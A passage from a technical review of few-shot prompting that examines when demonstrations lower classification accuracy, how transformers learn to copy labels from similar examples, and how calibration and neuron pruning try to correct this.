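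Each prompt had 32 demonstrations and an instruction to answer only "positive" or "negative". The models could generate only those two labels, so unreadable answers can't explain the results. As a control, Qiu and colleagues replaced demonstration sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The table shows accuracy on unedited sentences for eight of the fifteen models, averaged over 100 random draws of demonstrations.

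| Model | No demonstrations | Ordinary | All edited | All neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0% | 96.8% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
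| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Seven of the fifteen models scored at least 5 points lower with 32 correct but edited demonstrations than with none. Neutral sentences lowered scores much less, so a lack of useful demonstrations can't explain the whole drop. But the largest models in the newer families hardly changed, and even Llama 2 7B scored 95.0% when half of the demonstrations were ordinary. The test was also small and easy. All the zero-shot scores are consistent with a set of 110 sentences, of which most models got two or fewer wrong.

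Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edited demonstrations make the reversal of meaning so prominent that the model applies it to ordinary queries. Another possible explanation is that the model copies labels from demonstrations with similar wording, which would also predict the results of the opposite test. With edited queries and unedited demonstrations, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell to 48.0%, from 93.6% with no demonstrations. In both tests, the demonstration worded most like the query is likely to have the opposite label.

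If copying explains the whole loss and every copied label is wrong, the share of copied answers λ is

λ = 1 − accuracy with demonstrations / zero-shot accuracy

For Llama 2 7B, this gives 41% with edited demonstrations and 49% with edited queries. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gives 33% in both tests. The agreement is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it. The models might instead have learned from ordinary demonstrations to judge a sentence by its strongest sentiment word, and from edited ones to reverse that judgement. Removing only the demonstrations that closely match each query would help distinguish these explanations.

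Further evidence for copying is that a small number of edited sentences did less harm when Qiu and colleagues made them longer and less like the originals. But with 32 edited demonstrations, the smallest Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on edited queries fell from 58.2% to 15.8%. Copying can't explain this drop, because the edited demonstrations should have helped a model that copies.

The position of the edited demonstrations had no consistent effect. With 28 of the 32 demonstrations edited, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when the four unedited ones came first and 72.9% when their positions were random. Llama 3.1 8B did better with the unedited ones first, at 92.8% against about 89%.

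Qiu and colleagues also tested logic problems whose answer was "true", "false" or "uncertain". They added irrelevant facts to the eight demonstrations and shuffled the premises, which left every answer unchanged. On the hardest problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% with ordinary demonstrations to 51.9%, slightly below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. Most of the other models lost less and still did better than with no demonstrations. Irrelevant facts in a demonstration can do some harm even when its label stays the same, but they hurt Llama 3.1 8B far less than the reversed reviews did.

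### The effect of a longer prompt

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tried to separate the effect of the demonstrations' content from that of their length. The study tested twelve open models on two seven-class tasks in Ukrainian: classifying 204 news texts by topic and predicting the outcomes of 196 court cases. Two models gave no valid answers. For the other ten, demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on news but only 3.4 points on court cases.

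Some of the gain on news probably came from the demonstrations showing the model the answer format. Mistral 7B scored 54.4% with demonstrations and 6.9% without them, about half of what guessing among seven topics would give. The court demonstrations had little chance to help because Ovcharov cut them to 300 characters to fit the smaller models' prompts. The full texts were typically 5,000 to 30,000 characters long.

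Demonstrations made the prompts five to eight times as long. To measure what length alone does inside a model, Ovcharov replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length and compared the activations at the position where the model gives its answer:

shift = 1 − cosine similarity between the activations with and without the added text

content effect = shift from demonstrations − shift from random text

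In Llama 3.3 70B, the shift was 0.319 with demonstrations and 0.252 with random text. Random text produced 79% as much change as demonstrations, and the content effect was only 0.067. The paper's summary gives the share due to length as 40–79%, but by its own figures the share was below 40% in nine of the twelve models.

The total shift hardly predicted which models gained from demonstrations on the news task (correlation 0.20). The content effect predicted this better (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.043). This result is suggestive, but it rests on ten models, and leaving out one of them lowers the correlation to 0.50. Besides differing in meaning from real demonstrations, random text has no grammar and its words are harder to predict.

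The control measures how far length moves a model's activations, but not whether length makes its answers worse. Testing that would require scoring the answers that the models give after random text. The neutral sentences that Qiu and colleagues used come closer to such a test, because they fill the same places in the prompt and Qiu and colleagues scored the answers. These sentences made no difference to most of the newer models.

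Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, directly measured how extra text affects accuracy, although the text they added was not demonstrations. They tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with an unrelated document, an unrelated chat history or a misleading passage written to resemble the question. The table gives results for two of the models on BBQ, a multiple-choice test for social stereotypes, and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

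| Model and test | Nothing added | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, BBQ | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, BBQ | 93.0% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 81.6% | 76.5% | 76.7% | 76.3% |

On BBQ, the misleading passage lowered accuracy much more than unrelated text did, but on GPQA unrelated text lowered it nearly as much. A drop in accuracy after adding demonstrations to difficult questions is therefore weak evidence that the model was following the demonstrations, unless the experimenter also tests unrelated text of the same length.

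### Did demonstrations harm Llama 3.3 70B?

Ovcharov concludes that demonstrations harm Llama 3.3 70B, the only model to lose accuracy on both tasks. On the news task, it scored 58.3% without demonstrations and 55.9% with them. When Ovcharov kept the demonstrations in the prompt but blocked the final position from attending to them, accuracy rose to 59.3%.

With 204 texts, those percentages correspond to 119, 114 and 121 correct answers. The supposed harm is five fewer correct answers, and the recovery is seven more. The loss on court cases is two correct answers out of 196 cases.

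McNemar's test, which Ovcharov used to compare the prompts, considers only the texts on which exactly one of the two prompts gave the right answer. Suppose demonstrations spoiled five answers and corrected none, which would be the strongest possible evidence of harm from a net loss of five. The probability of a result at least this one-sided by chance would be

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06

Even that would miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and any corrected answers would weaken the evidence further. The recovery of seven could be significant if masking only corrected answers (p ≈ 0.02), but if it corrected 17 and made 10 others wrong, p would be about 0.25. The masked prompt classified only two more texts correctly than the zero-shot prompt.

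The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that demonstrations didn't help Llama 3.3, but it doesn't establish that they harmed it. Eight of the other nine models gained between 15 and 48 points on news. Llama 3.3 may not have gained because it already had one of the two highest zero-shot scores. Ovcharov also ran it in a compressed 4-bit form and acknowledges that the compression might be responsible.

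### Worked examples and reasoning models

Demonstrations for reasoning models often include a full solution as well as an answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such demonstrations help five open reasoning models. They took test questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. For each question, they retrieved similar problems from a collection of 114,000 with high-quality solutions.

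The examples lowered every model's accuracy on both AIME 2025 and GPQA. One example reduced accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points on AIME and 1 to 5 on GPQA. Three examples reduced it by up to 35 points on AIME and 4 to 8 on GPQA. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points, but the losses are unlikely to be due to chance because they occur in every model and grow with the number of examples.

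Wang and colleagues identify two causes in the models' written reasoning. Sometimes a model treated a similar problem as the same one. One example showed how to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, which involved splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22. The model copied the split, although the new problem had different requirements. In other cases, the example contained a useful method that the model failed to adapt.

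In another test, the model could see the example while it reasoned but not when it gave its final answer. Accuracy partly recovered but stayed below the level without examples, so at least part of the harm occurs during the reasoning.

These results have limited bearing on classification. AIME answers are whole numbers that differ from problem to problem, so examples supply no set of labels to choose from. GPQA answers are letters, but the letter B stands for something different in every question. The models copied steps of reasoning rather than labels. In both settings, though, similar wording can make a model treat two different inputs as alike, as might happen with the dull-dialogue review. The GPQA losses are no larger than those Lee and colleagues found when they gave some other models unrelated documents, so prompt length could account for part of them.

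Demonstrations can also help with difficult reasoning. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (September 2026) reported that demonstrations improved the predictions of nine models from seven families. The main task involved a hidden map, such as a four-by-four grid with a fruit at each point. The model saw a long walk from fruit to neighbouring fruit, then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. Each demonstration was a solved puzzle with its own arrangement of fruits, so the answer to one puzzle usually didn't help with the next.

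Accuracy rose with up to 32 demonstrations for all three Qwen3 base models that Matsutani and colleagues studied in detail, on all five map shapes. They could read the map's layout from the models' activations equally well with and without demonstrations. But erasing that information did more damage when the prompt contained demonstrations, which suggests that the solved puzzles in the demonstrations helped the models use a map they had already worked out. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that simpler shortcuts, such as ruling out candidates, also contributed.

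Demonstrations also improved results on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI tests, on choosing the next action on a website, and on finding a legal move in the board game Othello. The scoring on the visual puzzles was lenient because it gave credit for each correct square of the grid. Copying the input grid would score 51% on the first version of the test and 57% on the second.

The two studies are compatible because they used different kinds of examples. Wang and colleagues chose examples that closely resembled the question, which encourages a model to reuse their details. Matsutani and colleagues used examples with the same kind of task but different contents, so a model could reuse only the method. Their zero-shot prompts for the maps and visual puzzles also included a few input-output pairs for the puzzle being solved. The gains on these tasks therefore come from adding solved puzzles to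 prompts that already had examples, whereas the classification studies compare prompts with and without demonstrations.

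## Experiments on how copying is learned

A language model tends to reuse earlier parts of its prompt if doing so helped it predict the next token during training. Copying the label of a similar example often helps, even if the model can't do the task.

### Why training can reward copying

Suppose a model trains on two-class prompts in which the nearest demonstration has the query's label 90% of the time. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is minus the log-probability that the model gave the right label. If a model is right with probability p, and its confidence in each answer is also p, its average loss is

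loss = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A model that copies the nearest label is right 90% of the time, so its loss is 0.325 nats. A model that ignores the demonstrations and classifies the query correctly 80% of the time has a loss of 0.500 nats. The copier has the lower loss, although it has learned nothing about the task.

| What the model does | Nearest label right 90% of the time | Nearest label right 50% of the time |
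|---|---|---|
| Copies the nearest label | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Classifies the query alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Combines both | 0.252 | 0.500 |

The last row assumes that the two methods make unrelated errors. Combining them works best, but a model that already copies gains only 0.073 nats by learning to classify. The gain is 0.193 nats where the neighbour's label is uninformative. Copying therefore reduces the benefit of learning the task.

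The copier's loss of 0.693 in the right-hand column assumes that it has lowered its confidence to 50%. If it still gave the copied label a probability of 0.9, its loss would be 1.204, so prompts with uninformative neighbours strongly discourage confident copying. These prompts have to be fairly common, though, because if a model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, copying beats classifying when more than three quarters of the prompts have informative neighbours.

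These figures show which rule has the lowest loss, but not which one a model learns first. Researchers have studied that in small transformers.

### Data that favour looking up the answer

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth for the model to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy its label from the sequence instead. A second character appeared three times as well, so the model couldn't find the answer just by picking the most frequent label.

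To test lookup, Chan and colleagues used characters that the model had never seen and labelled them 0 and 1, with four examples of each. To test memory, they used familiar characters that didn't appear earlier in the sequence.

Lookup improved and memory got worse as the share of bursty sequences rose, and as the number of characters grew from 100 to 1,600 and then 12,800. Lookup also improved when each character had several possible labels and kept the same one only within a sequence. It improved when the images of each character varied more, even though variation makes matching harder, apparently because it made memorising harder still.

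When all characters were equally common, no model was good at both memorising them and looking up their labels in the prompt. The model learned both skills when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with about the same skew as word frequencies in many languages. It then memorised the common characters but never the rare ones. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, did not learn to look up labels when trained on the same data.

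In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) reproduced these effects of the data in a minimal network with only attention layers, so the pattern doesn't depend on a large or complicated model.

The experiments show that a model relies more on labels in its prompt when the answers are hard to memorise and the prompt usually contains a match. This kind of lookup isn't a fault, because the model must match the query to the right image before it copies the label.

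### Copying before matching

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) followed learning step by step in a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences with two labelled characters and a query that matched one of them. The labels came from a set of five and changed with every sequence, so memorising them did not help.

The model first learned to divide its probability equally between the two labels in the prompt without using the query, which is the faulty kind of label copying. At this stage its accuracy was about 50%, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels, and its loss stayed near 0.693 for a while. Induction heads then formed abruptly, and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The model also handled new characters and new pairs of labels.

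Copying any label from the prompt was thus an early step towards copying the right one. It reduced the loss from 1.609 to 0.693, which is more than half of the possible improvement. A model that can't represent the classes it needs to match might learn only this first step, as with the even-letters rule that Gao and Gao tested.

Several heads learned the same function. The strongest induction head reached about 98% accuracy on its own, but removing it lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point because the other heads compensated. When Singh and colleagues left only one second-layer head active during training, any of those heads could learn the task, although more slowly.

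They also held parts of the network's activity fixed during training to find out what delayed the abrupt improvement. They identified three components that had to develop together. One copies a label to the output, a step that earlier researchers had often assumed was easy to learn.

### When matching fades but copying remains

A model can also lose the ability to match after learning it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) kept each character's label fixed during training, as Chan and colleagues had done. One of the two demonstrations always showed the query's character, usually in a different drawing. The model could therefore copy the label from that demonstration or recall it from training.

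Lookup appeared early and later disappeared. After that, the model had learned in training which label belonged to the query and copied that label from the prompt, even if it stood beside the wrong character. It hadn't simply memorised the labels, because it did little better than chance when the right label was missing from the prompt. When the prompt contained the right label but not the query's character, the model chose correctly between the two labels 98.7% of the time. When the two demonstrations' labels were swapped, it still gave the label from training.

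The heads that copied labels hardly changed during this transition, although the model came to use them for a different rule. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved almost as they had with their own second layers. The heads in the first layer did change. They had passed information from each image to the label after it, which made matching possible, but later they stopped.

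The two rules also helped each other. A new model learned very slowly when only lookup could solve the task, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a model that had already learned to copy remembered labels.

This makes it harder to interpret tests that leave the right label out of the prompt. A large drop in accuracy shows that the model needs to see the label, but the model may still be choosing it from prior knowledge rather than from the demonstrations. Singh and colleagues found this combination in a very small model, and large language models may not work the same way.

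Lookup did not fade when the matching demonstration was the same drawing as the query. This made matching easier but the labels no easier to memorise, because each character still had 20 drawings. Lookup also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model with identical drawings, although training ended before it had disappeared completely in the comparison model. Near-duplicates in training can therefore make a model keep relying on its prompt.

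### Training without a reward for repetition

Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition. Şahin and colleagues tested how much this contributes to copying by training two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one model normally. For the other, called HAPAX, they ignored the loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the context. In the film-review prompt, for example, the second "negative" after "Sentiment:" would not count. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

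After 5,000 training steps, HAPAX correctly continued 13.3% of repeated random sequences, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. When the researchers trained a third model and ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, it scored 93.5%. The drop therefore came from removing the reward for repetition, not from training on fewer tokens.

They then gave the two main models prompts with five demonstrations. The table shows accuracy with ordinary prompts and with prompts that left out the query's label.

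| Task | Ordinary model, usual prompts | Ordinary model, label left out | HAPAX, usual prompts | HAPAX, label left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 64.6% | 2.7% | 17.4% | 36.8% |
| AG News | 32.7% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Average of 34 tasks | 20.6% | 15.1% | 19.5% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model almost never gave a label that wasn't in the prompt. But on sentiment, all five demonstrations then have the same wrong label, as in Liu's fixation tests, so the 2.7% score isn't clear evidence of blind copying.

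HAPAX did better on sentiment classification when the right label was missing from the prompt than when it was present. It seems to have learned to avoid repeating words from the prompt, probably because its training loss excluded tokens that completed a repeated pair. Six of the ten HAPAX attention heads that best matched earlier text made the repeated token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

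That is a serious drawback for classification, where the right label is usually in the prompt. HAPAX did better than the ordinary model on tasks that call for a new word each time, such as forming plurals (76.6% against 63.9%). The experiment shows that rewarding repetition causes much of the copying, but removing that reward altogether also removes useful copying.

### Copying before suppression

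Models can also learn to copy before they learn when not to. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models from different points in training on unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the missing name should be "Mary". A model that tends to copy repeated names would predict "John".

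Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name 31.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its predictions of ordinary text kept improving during the same period. Nine further training runs showed the same dip.

Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to heads that copied the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, the margin in favour of the right name increased by 0.18 to 0.80 nats in four models. They also changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, and the heads then promoted the new name. This is good evidence that the heads copy names and don't just happen to favour the wrong answer.

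In the finished model, another head suppresses the repeated name. At the low point, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. A thousand training steps later, it gave 85%, and the model had begun to recover. Transplanting the finished head into the early model raised accuracy from 31.7% to 68.7%, so the missing suppression was an important part of the problem.

This head resembles the brakes that Gao and Gao found, which lower the probability of the latest label. But Dahiya and Blondin studied names, and no one has shown that brakes on labels develop in the same order. Dahiya and Blondin also don't explain why copying comes first. The dip occurs within the first 3,000 of 143,000 training steps, so it can't by itself explain why finished models copy labels.

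### Meta-training and arbitrary labels

Developers can also train a model directly on prompts that contain demonstrations. Meta-training does this with many tasks to improve in-context learning on new ones. Min and colleagues included one such model, MetaICL, in their random-label experiments. It started as GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

Random labels lowered MetaICL's performance by 0.1 to 0.9 points, a smaller drop than for most other models. In classification, it kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations when every label was wrong. With direct scoring, it kept 95% of the benefit when the demonstrations were random sentences from unrelated text, paired with random labels. Min and colleagues suggest that meta-training teaches a model to rely on the format of demonstrations because the format is easier to use than the mapping from inputs to labels.

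They inferred this from performance and did not measure copying. Their results are consistent with a model that makes little use of which label goes with which input, but random demonstrations are a poor test of copying from similar ones. The demonstrations used in meta-training may partly explain these results. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrast Matters* that MetaICL's training examples were also random. The example most similar to the input would often have been a poor guide to the answer, so training would have done little to teach the model to use it.

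Symbol tuning replaces the labels in such training prompts with arbitrary ones. This discourages a model from relying on the labels' usual meanings, but not from copying. In the two-class example, copying the nearest label still gives a loss of 0.325. Ignoring the demonstrations now gives a loss of 0.693 instead of 0.500, because only the demonstrations show which word stands for which class. Arbitrary labels therefore increase the advantage of copying over ignoring the demonstrations.

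A model could also classify the query and then look up the name of its class, which is presumably what symbol tuning aims to teach. If it classified 80% of queries correctly and always found the right name, its loss would be 0.500, still higher than the copier's. Better scores on arbitrary or flipped labels after such training could come from either method, so they are at best indirect evidence about copying.

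An experiment in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) also tests whether the model follows new labels. The model had to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with the labels "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly. Fine-tuning helped, and fine-tuning with demonstrations in the prompt helped most. But fine-tuning can store the swapped labels in the model's weights, so this result doesn't show how much the model took from the prompt, or whether it copied.

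### A direct test outside classification

Malu and colleagues tested copying after training with demonstrations. They fine-tuned four models of one to eight billion parameters on translation, writing database queries, and turning requests into a formal notation. The training prompts contained up to five demonstrations, chosen either at random or to be as similar as possible to the query.

Models trained with random demonstrations gained little from a close match, and when one was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned without demonstrations. Models trained with similar demonstrations used close matches well but usually translated less accurately when there were none. Both results agree with the loss calculation, since a model learns to use demonstrations only if they are informative, and training teaches it less about the task itself if they always are.

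To measure copying, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the query in the prompt and then shuffled the labels, which in translation are whole sentences. A model that relied on similarity should give the sentence now attached to the paraphrase. They counted an output as blind copying if it resembled any of the other labels. Models trained with similar demonstrations had higher copy scores than other models, though the researchers describe the increase as mild.

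The score can overstate blind copying, because the query's correct translation is among those other labels. A model that recognised the correct translation and repeated it would count as a blind copier. Ordinary skill at translating would also raise the score. That skill probably doesn't explain the difference, since the models trained with random demonstrations relied more on what they had learned in training and still had lower copy scores. Recognising the correct translation could explain some of the difference. Leaving that translation out of the prompt would remove the problem.

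Two published examples are clearer, because the demonstrations were random and didn't include the right translation. Asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials into Lithuanian, a model trained with similar demonstrations copied the translation from the first demonstration, a statement that each tablet contains 121.3 mg of lactose. Another model, given a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report, copied the Tamil translation of a sentence about a fire at an Iraqi prison. These examples show that copying happens without a matching demonstration, but not how often.

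Near-duplicates made the trade-off stronger. When Malu and colleagues added paraphrases of all the training sentences to the pool, every prompt with similar demonstrations contained a paraphrase of its query. The resulting model did better when the test prompt contained a close match and much worse when it didn't.

To address this, they varied how similar the demonstrations were. Half of the training prompts had random demonstrations, a quarter had similar ones, and a quarter had one similar demonstration among random ones. They also added paraphrases to a tenth of the prompts in the first two groups. The resulting models did well with and without close matches, and their copy scores fell during training.

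The two-class example shows why variety might help. Suppose the nearest label is right 90% of the time in half of the prompts and uninformative in the other half. Always copying gives a loss of 0.611, and always classifying gives 0.500. A model that copies only when the nearest label is informative, and classifies otherwise, has a loss of 0.413, so training rewards it for checking similarity before copying.

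It is less clear that the variety has to be within each prompt. Without the paraphrases, a simple mixture of random prompts and similar prompts worked just as well. Malu and colleagues argue that such a mixture could teach a model to copy indiscriminately whenever the prompt as a whole looks similar to the query, but their results don't show this happening.

These experiments did not test classification, so the evidence for training classifiers on varied demonstrations is indirect. Copying may be harder to discourage in classification, because a copied label in a balanced two-class task is right half the time by chance, while a copied translation is nearly always wrong unless the two source sentences almost match. A direct test would be to train three versions of the same classifier, on random, similar and varied demonstrations, then give the nearest demonstration a wrong label and compare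 how often each version repeats it.

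## Tests of remedies

Varied training data may make a model copy less, but most people who build a few-shot classifier use a model that has already been trained. They can correct its output probabilities, switch off some of its neurons, or change the prompt.

### Subtracting a general preference

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed contextual calibration, which puts "N/A" in place of the query. The resulting label probabilities estimate what the model prefers with this prompt when the query has no content. The method then divides by them:

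answer = argmax over y of P(y | D, x) / P(y | D, "N/A")

Here D is the set of demonstrations and x is the query. The experiments averaged the probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, estimate the preference from M real queries instead, without needing their labels:

answer = argmax over y of [log P(y | D, x) − (1/M) Σ log P(y | D, xₘ)]

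About ten queries were enough for a good estimate.

Suppose the film-review prompt biases a model towards "negative", so that it gives "N/A" a 30% probability of being positive. The table shows four invented queries. The margin is the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", so the model answers "positive" when the margin is above zero.

| Query | Right answer | Probability of "positive" | Margin | After contextual calibration | After batch calibration |
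|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable review unlike any demonstration | positive | 45% | −0.20 | +0.65 | +0.90 |
| The dialogue review | positive | 20% | −1.40 | −0.55 | −0.30 |
| Mild complaint | negative | 23% | −1.20 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Harsh complaint | negative | 17% | −1.60 | −0.75 | −0.50 |

For the first review, contextual calibration gives 0.45/0.30 = 1.50 for "positive" and 0.55/0.70 = 0.79 for "negative", so the answer changes to "positive". This adds log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85 nats, to every margin. The four margins average −1.10, so batch calibration adds 1.10 nats to each.

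Both methods correct the first review, but neither corrects the dialogue review. Correcting it takes more than 1.40 nats, which would also make the mild complaint "positive". No fixed correction can avoid causing a new error, because adding the same amount to every margin keeps them in the same order, and copying from the dull-dialogue demonstration has pushed the dialogue review's margin below that of a real complaint. Testing with "N/A" can't reveal the problem, because "N/A" doesn't resemble that demonstration.

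### How well calibration works

When a prompt has only one demonstration, the model may be biased toward that demonstration's label by about the same amount on most queries, and calibration should then help. The table shows accuracy for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the four classification tasks where adding one demonstration lowered it.

| Task | No demonstrations | One demonstration | No demonstrations, calibrated | One demonstration, calibrated |
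|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 36.0% | 25.9% | 38.7% | 61.6% |
| AG News | 44.7% | 33.0% | 63.2% | 59.6% |
| TREC (question types) | 31.0% | 24.3% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| CB (inference) | 44.6% | 33.8% | 50.0% | 33.0% |

On DBPedia, adding the demonstration lowered accuracy by 10 points without calibration but raised it by 23 points with calibration, so most of the harm there came from a general pull towards the demonstration's label. On AG News and TREC, calibration raised accuracy, but adding the demonstration still caused a small loss. On CB, the loss was larger with calibration than without it.

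In CB, the task is to judge whether one text follows from another. Zhou and colleagues suggest that contextual calibration has trouble with such tasks because replacing both texts with "N/A" makes them identical. The model may then reasonably judge that one follows from the other, and calibration penalises this correct answer as if it were a bias. On QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%, while batch calibration raised it to 82.5%. Over 13 tasks, PaLM 2-S averaged 66.2% without calibration, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. *RBCorr* (2026) also found that batch calibration generally improved accuracy more than contextual calibration on Llama 3.1 8B.

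Guo and Yuan tested contextual calibration and batch calibration on 45 combinations of model and label words in which one label dominated the answers despite balanced demonstrations. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration balanced the answers in all 45 but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the margins contained no usable information about the query once the general preference for one label was removed. Balanced answers are therefore not enough to show that a model is classifying again. Calibration also only partly removed the fixation on identical labels that Liu found.

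Batch calibration also assumes that the average query should favour no label. Suppose 90 of 100 emails are legitimate, with an average margin of −2 for "spam", and ten are spam, with an average margin of +2. The overall average is −1.6, so the method adds 1.6 to every margin, and a legitimate email at −1 is classified as spam. When classes are unequal, developers should estimate the correction from a balanced sample, which requires some labelled examples.

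Another problem is that these corrections assume randomly sampled demonstrations, as *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) points out. When demonstrations are retrieved for each query, each query has its own prompt, and the model's label bias may differ from one prompt to the next. A developer could estimate the bias by running "N/A" through every prompt, but *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes such repeated estimation as impractical for real-time use.

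Calibration might also remove useful information. If all eight retrieved articles are about sport, the model will probably label the input "N/A" as sport too, and calibration will then lower the score of a label that is usually right. Balancing the labels of retrieved neighbours lowered accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests on tables, perhaps for the same reason. Nobody appears to have tested whether calibrating each retrieved prompt also lowers accuracy.

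The gains may not carry over to instruction-tuned models either. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks. Contextual calibration brought little or no improvement and made some instruction-tuned models worse. Reif and Schwartz suggest that the strings used for calibration, such as "N/A", differ too much from the inputs these models saw in training.

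### Calibrating on the demonstrations

Reif and Schwartz therefore estimated the preference from the demonstrations themselves. They removed one demonstration at a time and had the model classify its text using the rest, because the model could copy the label if that demonstration stayed in the prompt. They averaged the probabilities within each label first, so that unequal label counts would not distort the estimate. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, this leave-one-out method clearly beat contextual calibration and came close to fine-tuning on 16 examples. Accuracy still differed considerably between classes.

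Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, use a similar method called In-Context Calibration. For each demonstration, the model classifies the text once as written and once with its words shuffled, using the other demonstrations as the prompt. With K demonstrations,

b(y) = (1/K) Σ [λ P(y | D₋ᵢ, xᵢ) + (1 − λ) P(y | D₋ᵢ, shuffled xᵢ)]

answer = argmax over y of P(y | D, x) / b(y)

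D₋ᵢ means all the demonstrations except number i, and λ sets how much weight the unshuffled texts get. For a prompt with eight demonstrations, this takes 16 extra runs of the model.

The "demonstration shortcut" in their title is a model's reliance on what the demonstration texts already suggest to it, rather than on how the prompt pairs texts with labels. This is different from label copying. They prompted GPT-J with four labeled news articles, changing the articles but keeping the same four labels in the same order. When all four articles related to business, GPT-J gave "business" an average probability of 0.34 on a balanced test set. When all four related to technology, the average for "business" fell to 0.27, and the average for "technology" rose from 0.19 to 0.28.

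The table shows GPT-J's average macro F1, which gives every class equal weight, with eight demonstrations.

| Kind of task | Uncorrected | Unshuffled texts only (λ = 1) | Both (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Inference | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Detection (such as hate speech) | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Inference improved most, and did slightly better without shuffling, probably because shuffling the words hides how two sentences relate. But macro F1 can rise even when a model gets no better at classifying. On a balanced two-class task, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33 and one that guesses at random scores 0.50, so the whole gain on inference could come from switching from one repeated label to random guesses. On a balanced three-class task those scores are 0.17 and 0.33, so a score of 0.49 would require more than guessing. The inference datasets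 that Jang and colleagues cite include both kinds of task, so the average doesn't show how much better the models became at classifying.

With arbitrary labels, the average over all 27 datasets rose from 0.40 to 0.49. This suggests that the correction gives the mapping in the prompt more influence, but as with other scores on arbitrary labels, the gain could also come from copying similar demonstrations. The correction b(y) is the same for every query that uses the prompt, so it could not fix the prediction for the dialogue review without also shifting the scores for the mild complaint.

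### Pruning copying neurons

A remedy for copying that depends on the query has to act before the model computes its final probabilities. Ali and colleagues looked for neurons that promote copying and switched them off. These neurons are units in one kind of layer, which is an MLP layer in most of the transformers.

They used 300 of the vowel-counting prompts in which the right answer never appears, and concentrated on those where the model gave one of the two demonstrated counts. To score a neuron, they used integrated gradients. This method raises the neuron's weight from zero to its normal value in small steps, measures at each step how much the output responds, and adds up the responses. With 20 steps and a weight w,

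score ≈ (w/20) × Σ of the slope of |P(copied answer) − P(right answer)| at w/20, 2w/20, …, w

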